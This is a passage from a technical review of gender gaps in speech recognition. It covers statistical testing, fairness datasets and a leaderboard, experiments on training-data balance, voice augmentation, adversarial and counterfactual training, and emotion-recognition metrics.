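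The 2021 study of Casual Conversations sampled speakers, whereas Attanasio and colleagues sampled recordings in a way that preserved the mix of speakers. They then ran a t-test on the averages of their 1,000 samples. With enough samples, almost any difference becomes statistically significant in such a test, so a significant result is weak evidence that the gap would hold for other speakers. Fleurs doesn't identify its speakers, so they had to use software to group its recordings by voice.

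Liu and colleagues showed the effect of the speaker term by testing a recogniser on LibriSpeech, which has a "clean" test set with 40 speakers and a harder "other" set with 33. With the simple method, men's error rate was 0.86 times women's on the clean set (interval 0.76 to 0.97) and 1.34 times women's on the other set (1.23 to 1.46). Both results were statistically significant, but they pointed in opposite directions. Adding speaker terms barely changed the ratios, to 0.88 and 1.28, but widened the intervals to 0.67 to 1.14 and 0.93 to 1.76, so neither result was significant any more. This doesn't prove that the recogniser works equally well for men and women, because the data for the harder set are consistent with men having anywhere from 7% fewer errors to 76% more.

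How many speakers would be enough? Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a standard formula:

speakers per group > 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² / gap²

The spread is the standard deviation of error rates among speakers of the same group. The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In their example, with a spread of 15 points and a gap of 10, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group. But many of the gender gaps researchers report are around two points. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 880 speakers per group with the same spread, and about 100 with a spread of 5 points. More recordings per person help only a little, because they don't reduce the differences between people.

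### Controlling for what people said

Women and men in a test usually speak different sentences, and some sentences are harder to transcribe. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, accounts for this in the regression. The method feeds the correct transcript of each recording to the model under test, condenses the model's internal numbers for that text to eight, and adds those eight to the regression as extra terms. Liu also models added words separately from wrong and missing ones, because only the number of added words has no upper limit.

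The test used Qwen2-Audio, a downloadable speech language model, on the same two LibriSpeech sets. The table gives men's error rate divided by women's, so a figure above 1 means a higher error rate for men. The 2021 rows come from Liu and colleagues, who had tried to control for wording in a similar way, using an outside tool.

| Recogniser and test set | No controls | Speaker terms | Speaker terms and wording |
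|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 recogniser, clean | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 2021 recogniser, other | 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2-Audio, clean | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 or 0.82 |
| Qwen2-Audio, other | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

The two figures in one cell come from two ways of extracting the numbers. With Qwen2-Audio, the gap on the harder set disappears once the regression accounts for speakers and wording, and none of the gaps is significant with these controls. Liu concludes that the earlier differences came more from speakers and sentences than from gender.

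That fits the harder set well and the clean set less well, since there men still had about a fifth fewer errors after all the controls. Wording also accounts for different gaps in the two studies. In 2021 it removed the gap on the clean set and left most of the one on the harder set, while for Qwen2-Audio the reverse happened. The recognisers and the methods of representing text both differed, but with 33 to 40 speakers such reversals are unsurprising. (Liu applied the same method to a chat benchmark and found no significant gender difference there either.)

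Whether to control for wording depends on the question. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook recordings, so the speakers didn't choose their words and it makes sense to remove the effect of wording. But if women and men talk to a phone about different things, and the recogniser is worse at the subjects women raise, women get worse service. A regression that controls for wording would hide some of that gap.

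### Casual Conversations and Fair-Speech

A regression can only control for characteristics that a dataset records. Casual Conversations records few, because Meta built it mainly to test computer vision. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* that the 3,011 participants each made about fifteen one-minute videos in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans or Richmond. Only 0.1% chose "other" as their gender. Eight annotators judged each person's skin tone on a six-step scale. Meta later added word-for-word transcripts that include every "um" and repeated word.

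Casual Conversations has no labels for ethnicity, dialect or first language, so anyone checking whether men's higher error rates in it reflect dialect has only skin tone as a rough substitute. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) still uses the dataset to test models that handle images, sound and video, alongside a second version that covers several languages and adds speakers' locations.

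Fair-Speech is smaller but has more labels. Its 593 paid speakers, 321 women and 272 men, are aged 18 to 65. They recorded about 26,500 voice commands, averaging seven seconds each, on mobile devices. They also reported their ethnicity, income bracket and first language.

Participants in Fair-Speech answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words, so women and men may have said quite different things. Veliche and colleagues chose this design because people pause unnaturally when they read commands. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the dataset's wide gender gap to the voices themselves because the prompts were identical, but that explanation depends on participants having read the same words aloud.

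The mix of ethnicities can also differ between men and women. Veliche and colleagues note that men made far more of the Black speakers' recordings than women did, while the reverse was true for Asian speakers. They applied the regression to one of their models and found that men's error rate was 1.39 times women's, with an interval of 1.26 to 1.53. By their description, they included only one characteristic at a time, along with speaker terms. If so, the 1.39 still mixes the effects of gender and ethnicity.

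### ASR-FairBench

Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, built a public leaderboard on Fair-Speech that combines fairness and accuracy in one number. Anyone can submit a recogniser and get a result within minutes. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The recogniser transcribes a 10% sample of Fair-Speech, which is 2,648 recordings. A mixed-effects Poisson regression then predicts an error rate for each group.
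2. The leaderboard rescales these predictions, so that the group with the lowest error rate scores 100 and the group with the highest scores 0.
3. A weighted average of the group scores gives one score for each category, such as gender or ethnicity.
4. If the differences within a category are statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05), the leaderboard multiplies its score by p/0.05. A p-value of 0.01 leaves a fifth of the score.
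5. The average across categories is the overall fairness score. The final score is 10 × log10(fairness score / word error rate).

Whisper medium ranked first with a score of 29.41. Whisper tiny had a better fairness score than the larger Whisper models, but it made more errors, which kept it out of first place. Fine-tuned versions of two older models, wav2vec and HuBERT, did worse on fairness.

If the rescaling takes place within each category, as the formula implies, one gender scores 100 and the other 0 whether they are 0.1 or 10 points apart. The size of the gap then affects the fairness score only through the p-value, which also depends on the amount of test data. The same recogniser would get a lower fairness score from the full dataset than from the 10% sample, because a larger test makes the same gap more statistically significant.

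The final step also lets accuracy make up for unfairness. A recogniser with a fairness score of 80 and a 10% error rate gets 29.0, and so does one with a fairness score of 40 and a 5% error rate. Users of the second may be better off, since it makes half as many errors, but they can't tell from the combined score whether they belong to the group the recogniser serves worse. The leaderboard also publishes verdicts by category, from "severely biased" to "exemplarily fair", which are more informative than the rank.

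### What coarse groups hide

Herron and colleagues used Fair-Speech to show how broad categories mislead. They tested Whisper medium and two versions of wav2vec 2.0, and in the raw results men's error rate was roughly double women's, a far larger gap than most other studies find. The 31–45 group also had more errors than every other age group, although voices change little in middle age and a recogniser should do about equally well for speakers of 40 and 50. A gap with no plausible cause in the voice suggests that the groups differ in something else, so looking for such gaps is a useful check for any dataset.

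They then compared only groups that were alike in every recorded characteristic except one. The age difference disappeared, and the gender difference faded, with women doing much worse in some matched groups and men much worse in others. Only ethnicity had a consistent effect, with more errors for Black speakers whatever their other characteristics. They conclude that gender can reasonably be ruled out as a broad influence on error rates in Fair-Speech.

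That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Gender, four age bands, seven ethnic categories, three income brackets and a split between native and non-native English speakers make 336 combinations, with fewer than two speakers in each on average. Matching speakers this finely leaves groups well below the 35 that Herron and colleagues calculated were needed, so a real gap could easily go undetected.

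The published figures also suggest that ethnicity cannot explain the whole gender gap. Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 9.5% for Black speakers and an average of about 4.0% for everyone else. If every recording from a Black speaker came from a man, and gender made no difference within any ethnic group, the error rate would be about 7.6% for men and 4.0% for women. The actual rates were 7.9% and 3.9%. Some of the Black speakers were women, so ethnicity alone should produce an even smaller gap. Other imbalances may explain the rest, but gender may too, perhaps mainly among Black speakers.

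They also recommend removing speakers with extreme error rates, on the grounds that something peculiar to the person is probably to blame. But in Garnerin and colleagues' French broadcasts, removing such speakers would have hidden much of the gap against women. Reporting the median alongside the average shows the influence of these speakers without excluding anyone.

Fair-Speech also has no speakers under 18, so researchers cannot use it to test for the gaps that van Zee and colleagues often found between female and male adolescents.

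### What word error rate hides

Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, looked at 305 recent speech recognition papers from Interspeech, a major conference, and found that 180 reported only word error rate. In their examples, a recogniser transcribes "plastic snake" as "plastic snack", or "ask her" as "I ask her". Both errors count the same in word error rate, but the first scores about twice as high on semantic distance, which compares the meaning of whole sentences.

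Cheng and colleagues ran four recognisers on about 185,000 recordings from five datasets, including Common Voice and Fair-Speech, and scored the transcripts with six measures. For each measure, they fitted a regression on the dataset, the recogniser, and characteristics of the speaker and the recording. The regressions explained 4% of the variation in word error rate and 29% of the variation in embedding error rate, which takes account of how close in meaning the wrong word is to the right one. They conclude that word error rate misses much of the burden on speakers whom recognisers serve badly.

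The 29% is weaker support for this than it looks, because it includes differences between datasets and recognisers as well as between speakers. A measure that varies more between speakers also isn't necessarily closer to what users experience, and the study did not survey users. The study does show that the choice of measure can change how large a group difference appears. The direction of the gender gap stayed the same in this collection, since women's recordings were concentrated among those with lower embedding error rates. But some of those recordings come from Fair-Speech, where the imbalance between ethnic groups favours women whatever the measure.

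## What causes the recognition gap, and what narrows it?

Researchers have attributed gender gaps in speech recognition to a shortage of women in the training data, the acoustics of women's voices, differences in how women and men talk, and the way recognisers represent speech internally. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and trying the remedy is a good way to test the explanation. A gap can also narrow because a recogniser gets worse for the group it used to serve better, so the error rates for women and men matter as much as the difference between them.

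### The share of women in the training data

The most common explanation is that the training data includes too few women. Garnerin and colleagues offered it in 2019 for higher error rates on women's speech in French broadcasts, but it doesn't fully explain their results, because female and male anchors had the same median error rate.

The same researchers later tested the explanation directly in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021). They assembled three training sets of 3,816 LibriSpeech books each, in which women had read 30%, 50% or 70% of the books, and two smaller sets read only by men or only by women. They trained a new recogniser on each set and tested it on 87 books read by 40 other people.

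| Books read by women | Books in total | Women's error rate | Men's error rate | Gap in points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% | +5.6 | 12.3% |
| 30% | 3,816 | 10.9% | 8.3% | +2.6 | 9.7% |
| 50% | 3,816 | 11.0% | 9.1% | +1.9 | 10.2% |
| 70% | 3,816 | 9.6% | 8.3% | +1.3 | 9.0% |
| 100% | 2,671 | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 | 11.7% |

The gap shrank steadily as the share of women in the training set rose, but women had the lower error rate only when the set contained no men. As the share of women rose from 30% to 70%, their error rate fell by 1.3 points. Men's error rate was 8.3% at both ends, even though the number of books read by men dropped from 2,671 to 1,145.

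Training on recordings of men also helps a recogniser transcribe women. The 70% set adds 1,145 books by men to the 2,671 books by women in the all-women set, and this lowered women's error rate from 10.9% to 9.6%. The total amount of speech mattered even more. The same kind of model trained on all 5,466 books in the corpus had an overall error rate of 4.2% on these test recordings, less than half that of any model in the table.

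Garnerin and colleagues then drew two more balanced sets, changing only which books went into them. The overall error rates were 9.3% and 7.7%, compared with 10.2% for the first balanced set. Retraining on identical data from different random starting values made no significant difference, so the choice of speakers was probably responsible. They conclude that variation between individuals matters far more than gender in this kind of speech. That seems right for overall accuracy, but the gender gap was more stable. Women had the higher error rate in all three balanced sets, by 1.5 to 2.1 points, so the swing from +5.6 to −1.8 across the table is probably not due to the choice of speakers alone.

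ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ran a similar experiment on Whisper small, a recogniser already trained on a great deal of speech. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eleven sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings, with the share read by women ranging from 0% to 100%. They tested each copy on LibriSpeech's harder test set, which has 17 women and 16 men.

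| Women's share of fine-tuning data | Women's error rate | Men's error rate | Gap in points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | +2.62 | 10.26% |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | +0.06 | 8.45% |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | −1.47 | 8.88% |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | −0.46 | 8.24% |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | −0.79 | 9.59% |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | +0.78 | 8.72% |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | −0.44 | 8.72% |
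| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | −0.09 | 9.12% |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | −0.19 | 7.58% |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | −0.64 | 9.91% |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | −1.26 | 9.95% |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | −1.89 | 8.56% |

The gap between women's and men's error rates was smallest when the fine-tuning data contained no women, and overall accuracy was best when women made up 70%. ElGhazaly and colleagues infer a complex, nonlinear relationship and see the best balance of accuracy and fairness at 60–70% women, but the differences look more like noise. A straight line fitted to women's eleven error rates is almost flat. The line for men rises by about one point from 0% to 100% women, but the scatter is wide enough for chance to explain that. Between 70% and 80% women, the error rate jumped by 2.1 points for women and 2.6 for men, and such a small change in the mix can hardly have caused either jump. Repeating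 the fine-tuning several times with each mix would show how much the results vary by chance.

Fine-tuning removed most of the original gap by lowering women's error rate more than men's. Even with no women in the fine-tuning data, women's error rate fell by 3.2 points and men's by 0.7. Whisper probably learned mostly the style of audiobooks and their transcripts, which it could learn from readers of either gender.

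ElGhazaly and colleagues also compared the training sets on text difficulty, similarity in meaning to the test text, and pitch. The first two hardly differed between sets. Pitch did, and they suggest that sets dominated by one gender did worse because they lacked high or low voices. But the all-male and all-female sets, which should have done worst if this were right, came third and fourth out of eleven in overall accuracy.

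The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Garnerin and colleagues trained recognisers from scratch, so those models learned only from the speech in their training sets. Whisper had already been trained on a huge collection of speech, and a few thousand extra recordings can't change the overall gender balance of its training data much.

Both experiments show why equal numbers do not guarantee equal errors. A training set that is half female may still contain no woman with a low voice or a Scottish accent, and Garnerin and colleagues suggest that how closely the training voices match the test voices matters more than the gender label. One group's voices may also vary more than the other's, and so need more recordings to reach the same accuracy. Balancing the training set also does not remove differences in the test, where the women may have worse microphones or harder sentences.

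### Pitch and resonance

If recognisers lack practice with women's voices, developers can manufacture some. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, did this with 504 hours of English TED talks, in which men spoke about 70% of the segments. Their software alters a recording in four steps:

1. It tracks the speaker's pitch through the recording and finds the median.
2. It draws a new median at random, typically near 250 Hz for a female voice or 140 Hz for a male one.
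3. It multiplies the whole pitch curve by the ratio of the new median to the old, which preserves the melody of the sentence. If the median goes from 125 to 250 Hz, every pitch value doubles.
4. To move the resonances, it scales all frequencies by 1.2 for a female voice or 0.8 for a male one. It then restores the pitch and the length of the recording, so that only the resonances stay changed.

In the version that worked best, each recording had a 50% chance of being altered in each round of training. The new voice was equally likely to be female or male, whatever the speaker's gender, which raised the female share of the training voices from 30% to about 40%. If the new voice had the same gender as the speaker, only the pitch changed.

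They also tried turning 70% of men's recordings into female voices and 30% of women's into male ones, which they describe as a perfect balance. But if those percentages apply to each recording, as described in the paper, about 70% of the voices would have been female (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.70). This version did slightly worse than the random one.

The table compares ordinary training with the random version on two sets of talks.

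| Test set | Training | Women's error rate | Men's error rate | Gap in points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 talks | Original voices | 8.51% | 10.79% | −2.28 | 10.10% |
| 27 talks | With altered voices | 7.67% | 10.50% | −2.83 | 9.65% |
| 12 talks | Original voices | 8.72% | 6.59% | +2.13 | 7.53% |
| 12 talks | With altered voices | 8.10% | 6.62% | +1.48 | 7.28% |

Women's error rate fell by a relative 9.9% on the larger set and 7.1% on the smaller one, while men's stayed about the same or improved slightly. This narrowed the gap on the smaller set, where women had been doing worse than men, but widened it on the larger set, where women had been doing better. A developer who looked only at the size of the gap would adopt the method based on the smaller set and reject it based on the larger one, even though it helped women on both without hurting recognition for men.

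The two sets probably started with opposite gaps because of their speakers' accents. Ten of the twelve speakers in the smaller set were American, compared with only a third in the larger set. In the larger set, the men's accents ranged from Northern European to Kenyan, while most of the non-American women were native English speakers.

Fucci and colleagues tested which steps of the method mattered. Without the change in resonances, women lost about 37% of their improvement. When the software also kept the new pitch within the range of the speaker's own gender, the overall benefit disappeared and men did worse than with ordinary training. A standard technique that randomly stretches or squeezes all frequencies by up to 10%, regardless of gender, raised error rates for women and men on both test sets.

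The largest gains came at unusual pitches. Errors fell by around 10% or more for women speaking at 200–230 Hz and 270–280 Hz, and for men at 100–110 Hz and around 180 and 220 Hz. Women's and men's ranges overlap near 200–220 Hz, so the method seems to help people whose pitch is rare in the training data, regardless of gender.

Attanasio and colleagues looked for acoustic causes in the recordings they used to test Whisper and SeamlessM4T, measuring the speakers' pitch, loudness and speaking rate. Women and men differed significantly in most combinations of dataset and language, but those differences seldom correlated with the gap in error rates. One exception was SeamlessM4T on European Parliament speeches, where pitch and the gap had a strong correlation of −0.83.

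Regressions on the acoustic features explained 24% of the variation in the gaps on average, and 42% at most. These figures overstate how much the features explain, because with 19 languages, three unrelated predictors would explain about 17% of the variation by chance. For individual recordings, the features explained only 3% of the variation in error rates on average.

These results are compatible with those of Fucci and colleagues if accuracy depends on how rare a voice is in the training data. A pitch of 230 Hz is neither hard nor easy to transcribe in itself, and a test recording can't be used to tell how many similar voices the recogniser learned from. Checking that for Whisper would require its training data, which are not public.

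The gap can also have causes outside the recogniser. Phone networks compress speech with software called a codec, and Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Altwlkany and others that found phone codecs degrade women's speech more than men's. A recogniser that worked equally well for women and men on studio recordings might therefore make more errors for women on phone calls. The remedy would be to train it on compressed speech or change the codec, and adding more clean recordings of women might not help much.

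### Words and speaking style

Some researchers attribute women's lower error rates in certain tests to differences in how women and men talk. Fucci and colleagues summarise this explanation as women in those datasets keeping closer to standard pronunciation and men hesitating and restarting more often. Attanasio and colleagues mention the same explanation for studies of conversational Dutch and English. It fits those cases. But if it held generally, women should do best in informal speech, and they had higher error rates on Dutch informal television.

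Attanasio and colleagues also tested whether vocabulary explains the gaps in their data. For each recording, they counted the words of each grammatical type and the names of people, places and organisations, which recognisers often get wrong. They calculated lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content, unlike "the" and "of". Women and men differed on these measures in some datasets and languages, including some in which people read prepared sentences. The measures explained 9% of the variation in error rates on average, and none correlated significantly with the gap.

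That result does not rule out factors the study did not measure, such as hesitations, background noise and accent. It also concerns broad averages, and a regression on word types would miss a problem limited to a few topics. Still, there is little evidence that evening out vocabulary would close the gap.

### How encoders represent women's and men's speech

Attanasio and colleagues found a clearer pattern inside Whisper. For 19 languages in Common Voice, they compared the gender gap in recognition with how well their classifiers could tell women's speech from men's in the encoder's output. The correlation was −0.65, meaning that Whisper tended to recognize women's speech better, relative to men's, in languages where the classifiers separated the genders more easily.

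The correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on nineteen languages, and its 95% confidence interval is about −0.85 to −0.28. The classifiers' success had almost no correlation with women's or men's error rates taken separately, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. Whisper may have learned from more women's speech in some languages than in others, which could have both made the genders easier to tell apart and lowered women's error rate.

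Attanasio and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce gender gaps by making gender harder to read from the encoder's output. But if anything, the correlation they found points the other way, since women did relatively better where gender was easier to read. Whether hiding gender helps depends on how an encoder processes women's speech.

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, studied the recognition gap at the level of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, such as the "p" in "pat" and the "b" in "bat". An encoder turns each spoken phoneme into a list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. Transcription is easy if the points for "p" form a tight cluster far from those for "b".

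The clusters can disadvantage a group in two ways. The group's points may sit in a different place from everyone else's, so software trained mostly on other people mistakes them for another sound. Herron and colleagues call this embedding bias. Or the points may be centred correctly but more scattered, so more of them fall close to the wrong sound. Training on more of the group's speech can correct a misplaced cluster, but it helps less with scatter.

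They used the Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset, which has clean recordings and detailed information about its speakers. To isolate gender, they compared only adult native speakers of American English with no ethnicity label. They tested six encoders, including two versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper medium, in two ways:

- **Training a classifier on one gender.** They trained a simple classifier to name phonemes from the encoder's numbers, using only women, only men or an equal mix, with the same number of speakers each time. If women's points sit in a different place, a classifier trained on women should do better on other women than the mixed one. It did so in the encoders' early layers, and the same held for men. The advantage shrank in the later layers, where phoneme recognition is better.
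- **Measuring scatter.** For each speaker, they took 30 examples of each phoneme and measured the distance from each example to its three nearest neighbours. The distances were similar for women and men. They were larger for children than for adults, and larger for African American speakers than for white ones.

Across the six encoders, phoneme recognition scores differed between women and men by 0.03% to 0.86%. The gap was 2.7% to 4.2% between adults and children, and 4.5% to 7.7% between dialect groups. Herron and colleagues conclude that scatter is probably a bigger obstacle to fairness than misplaced clusters. These encoders represented women's and men's phonemes about equally well, so there was almost no gender gap to explain.

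This result is evidence against the idea that women's voices are inherently harder to process, at least for adult Americans in clean recordings. The gaps in other tests may come from conditions that Sonos excludes, such as noise, unusual accents and spontaneous speech, or from a later stage of the recogniser that assembles sounds into words. Herron and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently, and that errors in automatic phoneme labelling may have inflated the scatter for some groups.

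### Training an encoder to hide gender

Adversarial training is meant to remove gender information from an encoder's output, on the theory that a recogniser cannot treat women and men differently if it cannot distinguish them. Developers usually attach a gender classifier to the encoder while training the encoder to transcribe.

In ordinary training, the software measures the recogniser's error, works backwards through the network and calculates how to change each internal weight to reduce that error. The list of these calculations is called the gradient. For adversarial training, developers insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier. On the way forward, the layer passes the encoder's numbers on unchanged. On the way back, it flips the sign of the classifier's gradient. The classifier's weights therefore change to detect gender better, while the encoder's weights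 change to make gender harder to detect. The encoder also receives the usual corrections from transcription:

change to encoder = −step size × (gradient of transcription error − λ × gradient of gender-classification error)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight training gives to hiding gender relative to transcribing well. If λ is too small, the encoder hardly changes, and if it is too large, the encoder may discard information it needs to tell sounds apart.

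Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FairASR*, built a version of this for the stage before an encoder learns to transcribe. They started with a fairly small encoder already trained on LibriSpeech and continued its training on Fair-Speech:

1. The software makes a copy of each recording with some stretches of time and some frequencies blanked out.
2. The encoder turns every recording and every copy into one list of numbers.
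3. One training objective pulls the list for each recording towards the list for its copy and pushes it away from all the others. This teaches the encoder to keep whatever identifies a recording despite the damage.
4. Another objective pulls together recordings from the same demographic group and pushes the groups apart, but its gradient passes through a reversal layer. The encoder therefore learns the opposite, which is to mix the groups.
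5. The encoder then learns to transcribe in the ordinary way.

Kim and colleagues compared FairASR with a version that omitted step 4. They calculated the relative gap by dividing the difference between men's and women's error rates by the higher rate, which was men's in every case.

| Training | Women's error rate | Men's error rate | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step 4 | 5.31% | 8.00% | −2.69 | 33.6% |
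| FairASR, λ = 0.1 | 5.68% | 8.47% | −2.79 | 32.9% |
| FairASR, λ = 0.01 | 5.64% | 8.71% | −3.07 | 35.2% |
| FairASR, λ = 1 | 5.46% | 8.26% | −2.80 | 33.9% |

The main version, with λ = 0.1, narrowed the relative gap by 0.7 percentage points but raised error rates for both women and men, and the overall rate went from about 6.6% to 7.0%. The relative gap shrank only because women's error rate rose by a slightly larger proportion, 7.0% against 5.9% for men. In percentage points the gap grew. With the other two values of λ, even the relative gap was wider than without step 4.

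The larger improvements that Kim and colleagues report for other characteristics have a similar explanation. The relative gap between native and non-native English speakers fell from 16.7% to 12.2% because the error rate rose more for non-native speakers, who had been doing better (from 5.68% to 6.31%), than for native speakers (from 6.82% to 7.19%). Of the 18 groups in their main comparison, 16 had more errors with FairASR.

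The gender comparison also rests on a small test set of about 2,550 recordings, so a change of 0.7 points in the relative gap could easily be chance. The public version of Fair-Speech lacks speaker identifiers, as Herron and colleagues point out, so the same people's voices probably occur in both the training and the test recordings. That would make all the versions look better than they are, though it wouldn't necessarily favour one over another.

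Herron and colleagues tried a different form of adversarial training on their phoneme data, training the encoders to make the speaker's identity easier to detect in a middle layer and harder to detect in a later one. The method needs no demographic labels because it uses identity rather than gender. It changed neither the position nor the scatter of the phoneme clusters for any group, except in some early layers where phoneme recognition is poor. They argue that this kind of training addresses misplaced clusters, and the later layers already had few of those. For gender, the test couldn't have shown much improvement because the gap was already close to zero. But they also write that such methods have not had "exemplary" results in speech recognition, citing five earlier studies, including FairASR.

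### Erasing gender from a finished model

Linear erasure removes gender from the encoder's output without changing how the encoder learned. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), by Krishnan and colleagues, applied it to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two widely used encoders. In its simplest form the technique works as follows:

1. Researchers collect the encoder's numbers for many recordings by women and men.
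2. They train a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers. The weights define a direction in space, with women's recordings towards one end and men's towards the other.
3. They subtract from each recording's numbers the part that lies along this direction.
4. If a new linear classifier can still predict gender, they repeat the procedure with the direction it has found.

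In symbols, if x is the list of numbers for a recording and w is the list of weights, the new list is

x′ = x − ((x · w) / (w · w)) × w

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Suppose a list has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and gender depends only on the first, so w = (1, 0). The result is x′ = (0, 4). Every recording now has a zero in the first position, so nothing along that direction distinguishes women from men.

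Krishnan and colleagues erased gender from every layer in this way, and the overall error rate hardly changed. Transcription evidently does not depend on the gender information that a linear classifier can detect. They also found that this information is concentrated, which fits Attanasio and colleagues' results for Whisper. Their classifiers detected gender best at the very start of a recording and less well while the person was talking.

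The study did not report error rates by gender, so it gives no evidence that erasure narrows the gap. The overall error rate hardly changed, so either both groups' rates stayed about the same or one rose as the other fell. The first is more likely, because a recogniser that transcribes just as well without the gender information probably wasn't using it in a way that harmed women or men. Erasure also leaves behind any gender information that only a more complex classifier could detect.

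### Counterfactual training

A developer can require that changing a speaker's gender makes no difference to the transcript, instead of hiding gender. *Counterfactually Fair Automatic Speech Recognition* (Sari, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo, 2021) defines a recogniser as fair if the probabilities it gives to all possible transcripts would stay the same if the speaker's gender, age, education or race were different. This condition is counterfactual because it compares a real speaker with a hypothetical version of that speaker.

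In outline, each training step works like this. The recogniser processes a recording and a counterpart with the same words but a voice typical of another group. It calculates the probabilities of possible transcripts for both. Training then reduces the usual transcription error plus a penalty for any difference between the two sets of probabilities:

total error = transcription error + λ × difference between the speaker and the counterpart

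Suppose the recogniser gives "call my sister" a probability of 0.8 when a man says it and 0.6 for the female counterpart. The penalty pushes the two probabilities together, but it is equally low whether both become 0.6 or both become 0.8. Only the transcription error term favours 0.8, so the relative weight of the two terms matters a great deal.

Sarı's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Speech Embeddings for Speaker Adaptation and Speech Understanding* (2021), describes three forms of the penalty. "Equalized counterfactual odds" is the strictest. "Counterfactual equal opportunity" relaxes it so that, in the usual sense of that term, equality has to hold only for the correct answer, here the correct transcript. "Counterfactual posterior matching" makes the recogniser's output probabilities for the two voices agree. According to the literature review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*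 (2022), the tests used LibriSpeech and CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, and counted wrong characters instead of wrong words.

Sarı reports that counterfactual training lowered the overall error rate and reduced the disparity between groups. Even without the separate rates, we can infer that the worse-served group improved, assuming two groups in fixed proportions. If its error rate had stayed the same or risen, the gap could have narrowed only if the better-served group's error rate had risen, which would have raised the overall rate. The same inference does not hold for FairASR, because its overall error rate rose.

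A weakness of this approach is that the counterpart to each original voice has to be a converted one. A recogniser may learn to ignore conversion artifacts and still treat real women and men differently. Results on real speakers, such as Sarı's figures for different groups, are therefore more convincing than a small difference between original and converted voices.

### Whether improvements carry over to other speech

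Most of these studies measure fairness on the same kind of speech that they used for training. In *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), ElGhazaly and others from the same group also measured it on other speech. They fine-tuned a Whisper model on Fair-Speech in four ways: ordinary fine-tuning, rebalancing the demographic groups, adding copies of the recordings with the speaker's gender swapped, and using a training objective that encourages the encoder to represent women's and men's speech alike. They then tested each version on Fair-Speech and three other collections, including LibriSpeech.

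The method that was fairest on Fair-Speech was the least fair on the other datasets. The gains from rebalancing the groups carried over more consistently. The training objective that encouraged similar representations gave stable improvements across datasets with little loss of accuracy, and it left the mix of training data unchanged. Hiding gender worked better here than in FairASR, which suggests that the details of the method and the starting model matter as much as the general idea.

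The finding also affects how to interpret the experiments on training data. ElGhazaly and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper small on men's audiobooks and measured a gap of 0.06 points on other audiobooks. A developer building a recogniser for phone calls or meetings would have little reason to expect the same gap, and would need to measure women's and men's error rates on that kind of speech before and after any change.

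## Do emotion recognisers work equally well for women and men?

Recent emotion recognisers score about the same for women and men when results are averaged over all emotions. For individual emotions, the differences are often large, and which group does better depends mostly on the training dataset. These results are harder to interpret than transcription error rates because anyone can check a transcript against the recording, while the "correct" emotion is usually decided by a vote among a few listeners.

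### How a recording gets its label

Researchers collect emotional speech from actors or from existing recordings. In IEMOCAP, a widely used English dataset, ten actors perform conversations in pairs of one woman and one man. In CREMA-D, also in English, 91 actors speak in six emotions. MSP-Podcast (American English) and BIIC-Podcast (Taiwanese Mandarin) contain podcast clips, so their emotions are mostly unrehearsed.

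Several people then listen to each clip and choose an emotion. MSP-Podcast uses at least five raters per clip, and IEMOCAP uses at least three from a group of six. The most common choice becomes the label. If two raters hear frustration and one hears anger, the clip is labelled frustrated, and the label doesn't show the disagreement. Some researchers keep the vote shares instead, which would make this clip two-thirds frustrated and one-third angry.

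An emotion recogniser usually consists of a speech encoder and a small classifier. The classifier combines the encoder's output into one list of numbers for the whole clip, then uses it to calculate a score for each emotion. Training adjusts the classifier, and sometimes the encoder too, so that the scores match the raters' labels more closely.

### F1, demographic parity and equalised odds

The usual accuracy score is F1, which combines precision and recall. For sadness, precision is the share of clips the classifier labels sad that raters also labelled sad. Recall is the share of clips raters labelled sad that the classifier identifies.

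F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging F1 over all emotions gives the macro-F1.

Demographic parity means that the classifier gives women and men each answer equally often:

P(answer | woman) = P(answer | man)

Equalised odds requires this separately among clips with the same label:

P(answer | label, woman) = P(answer | label, man)

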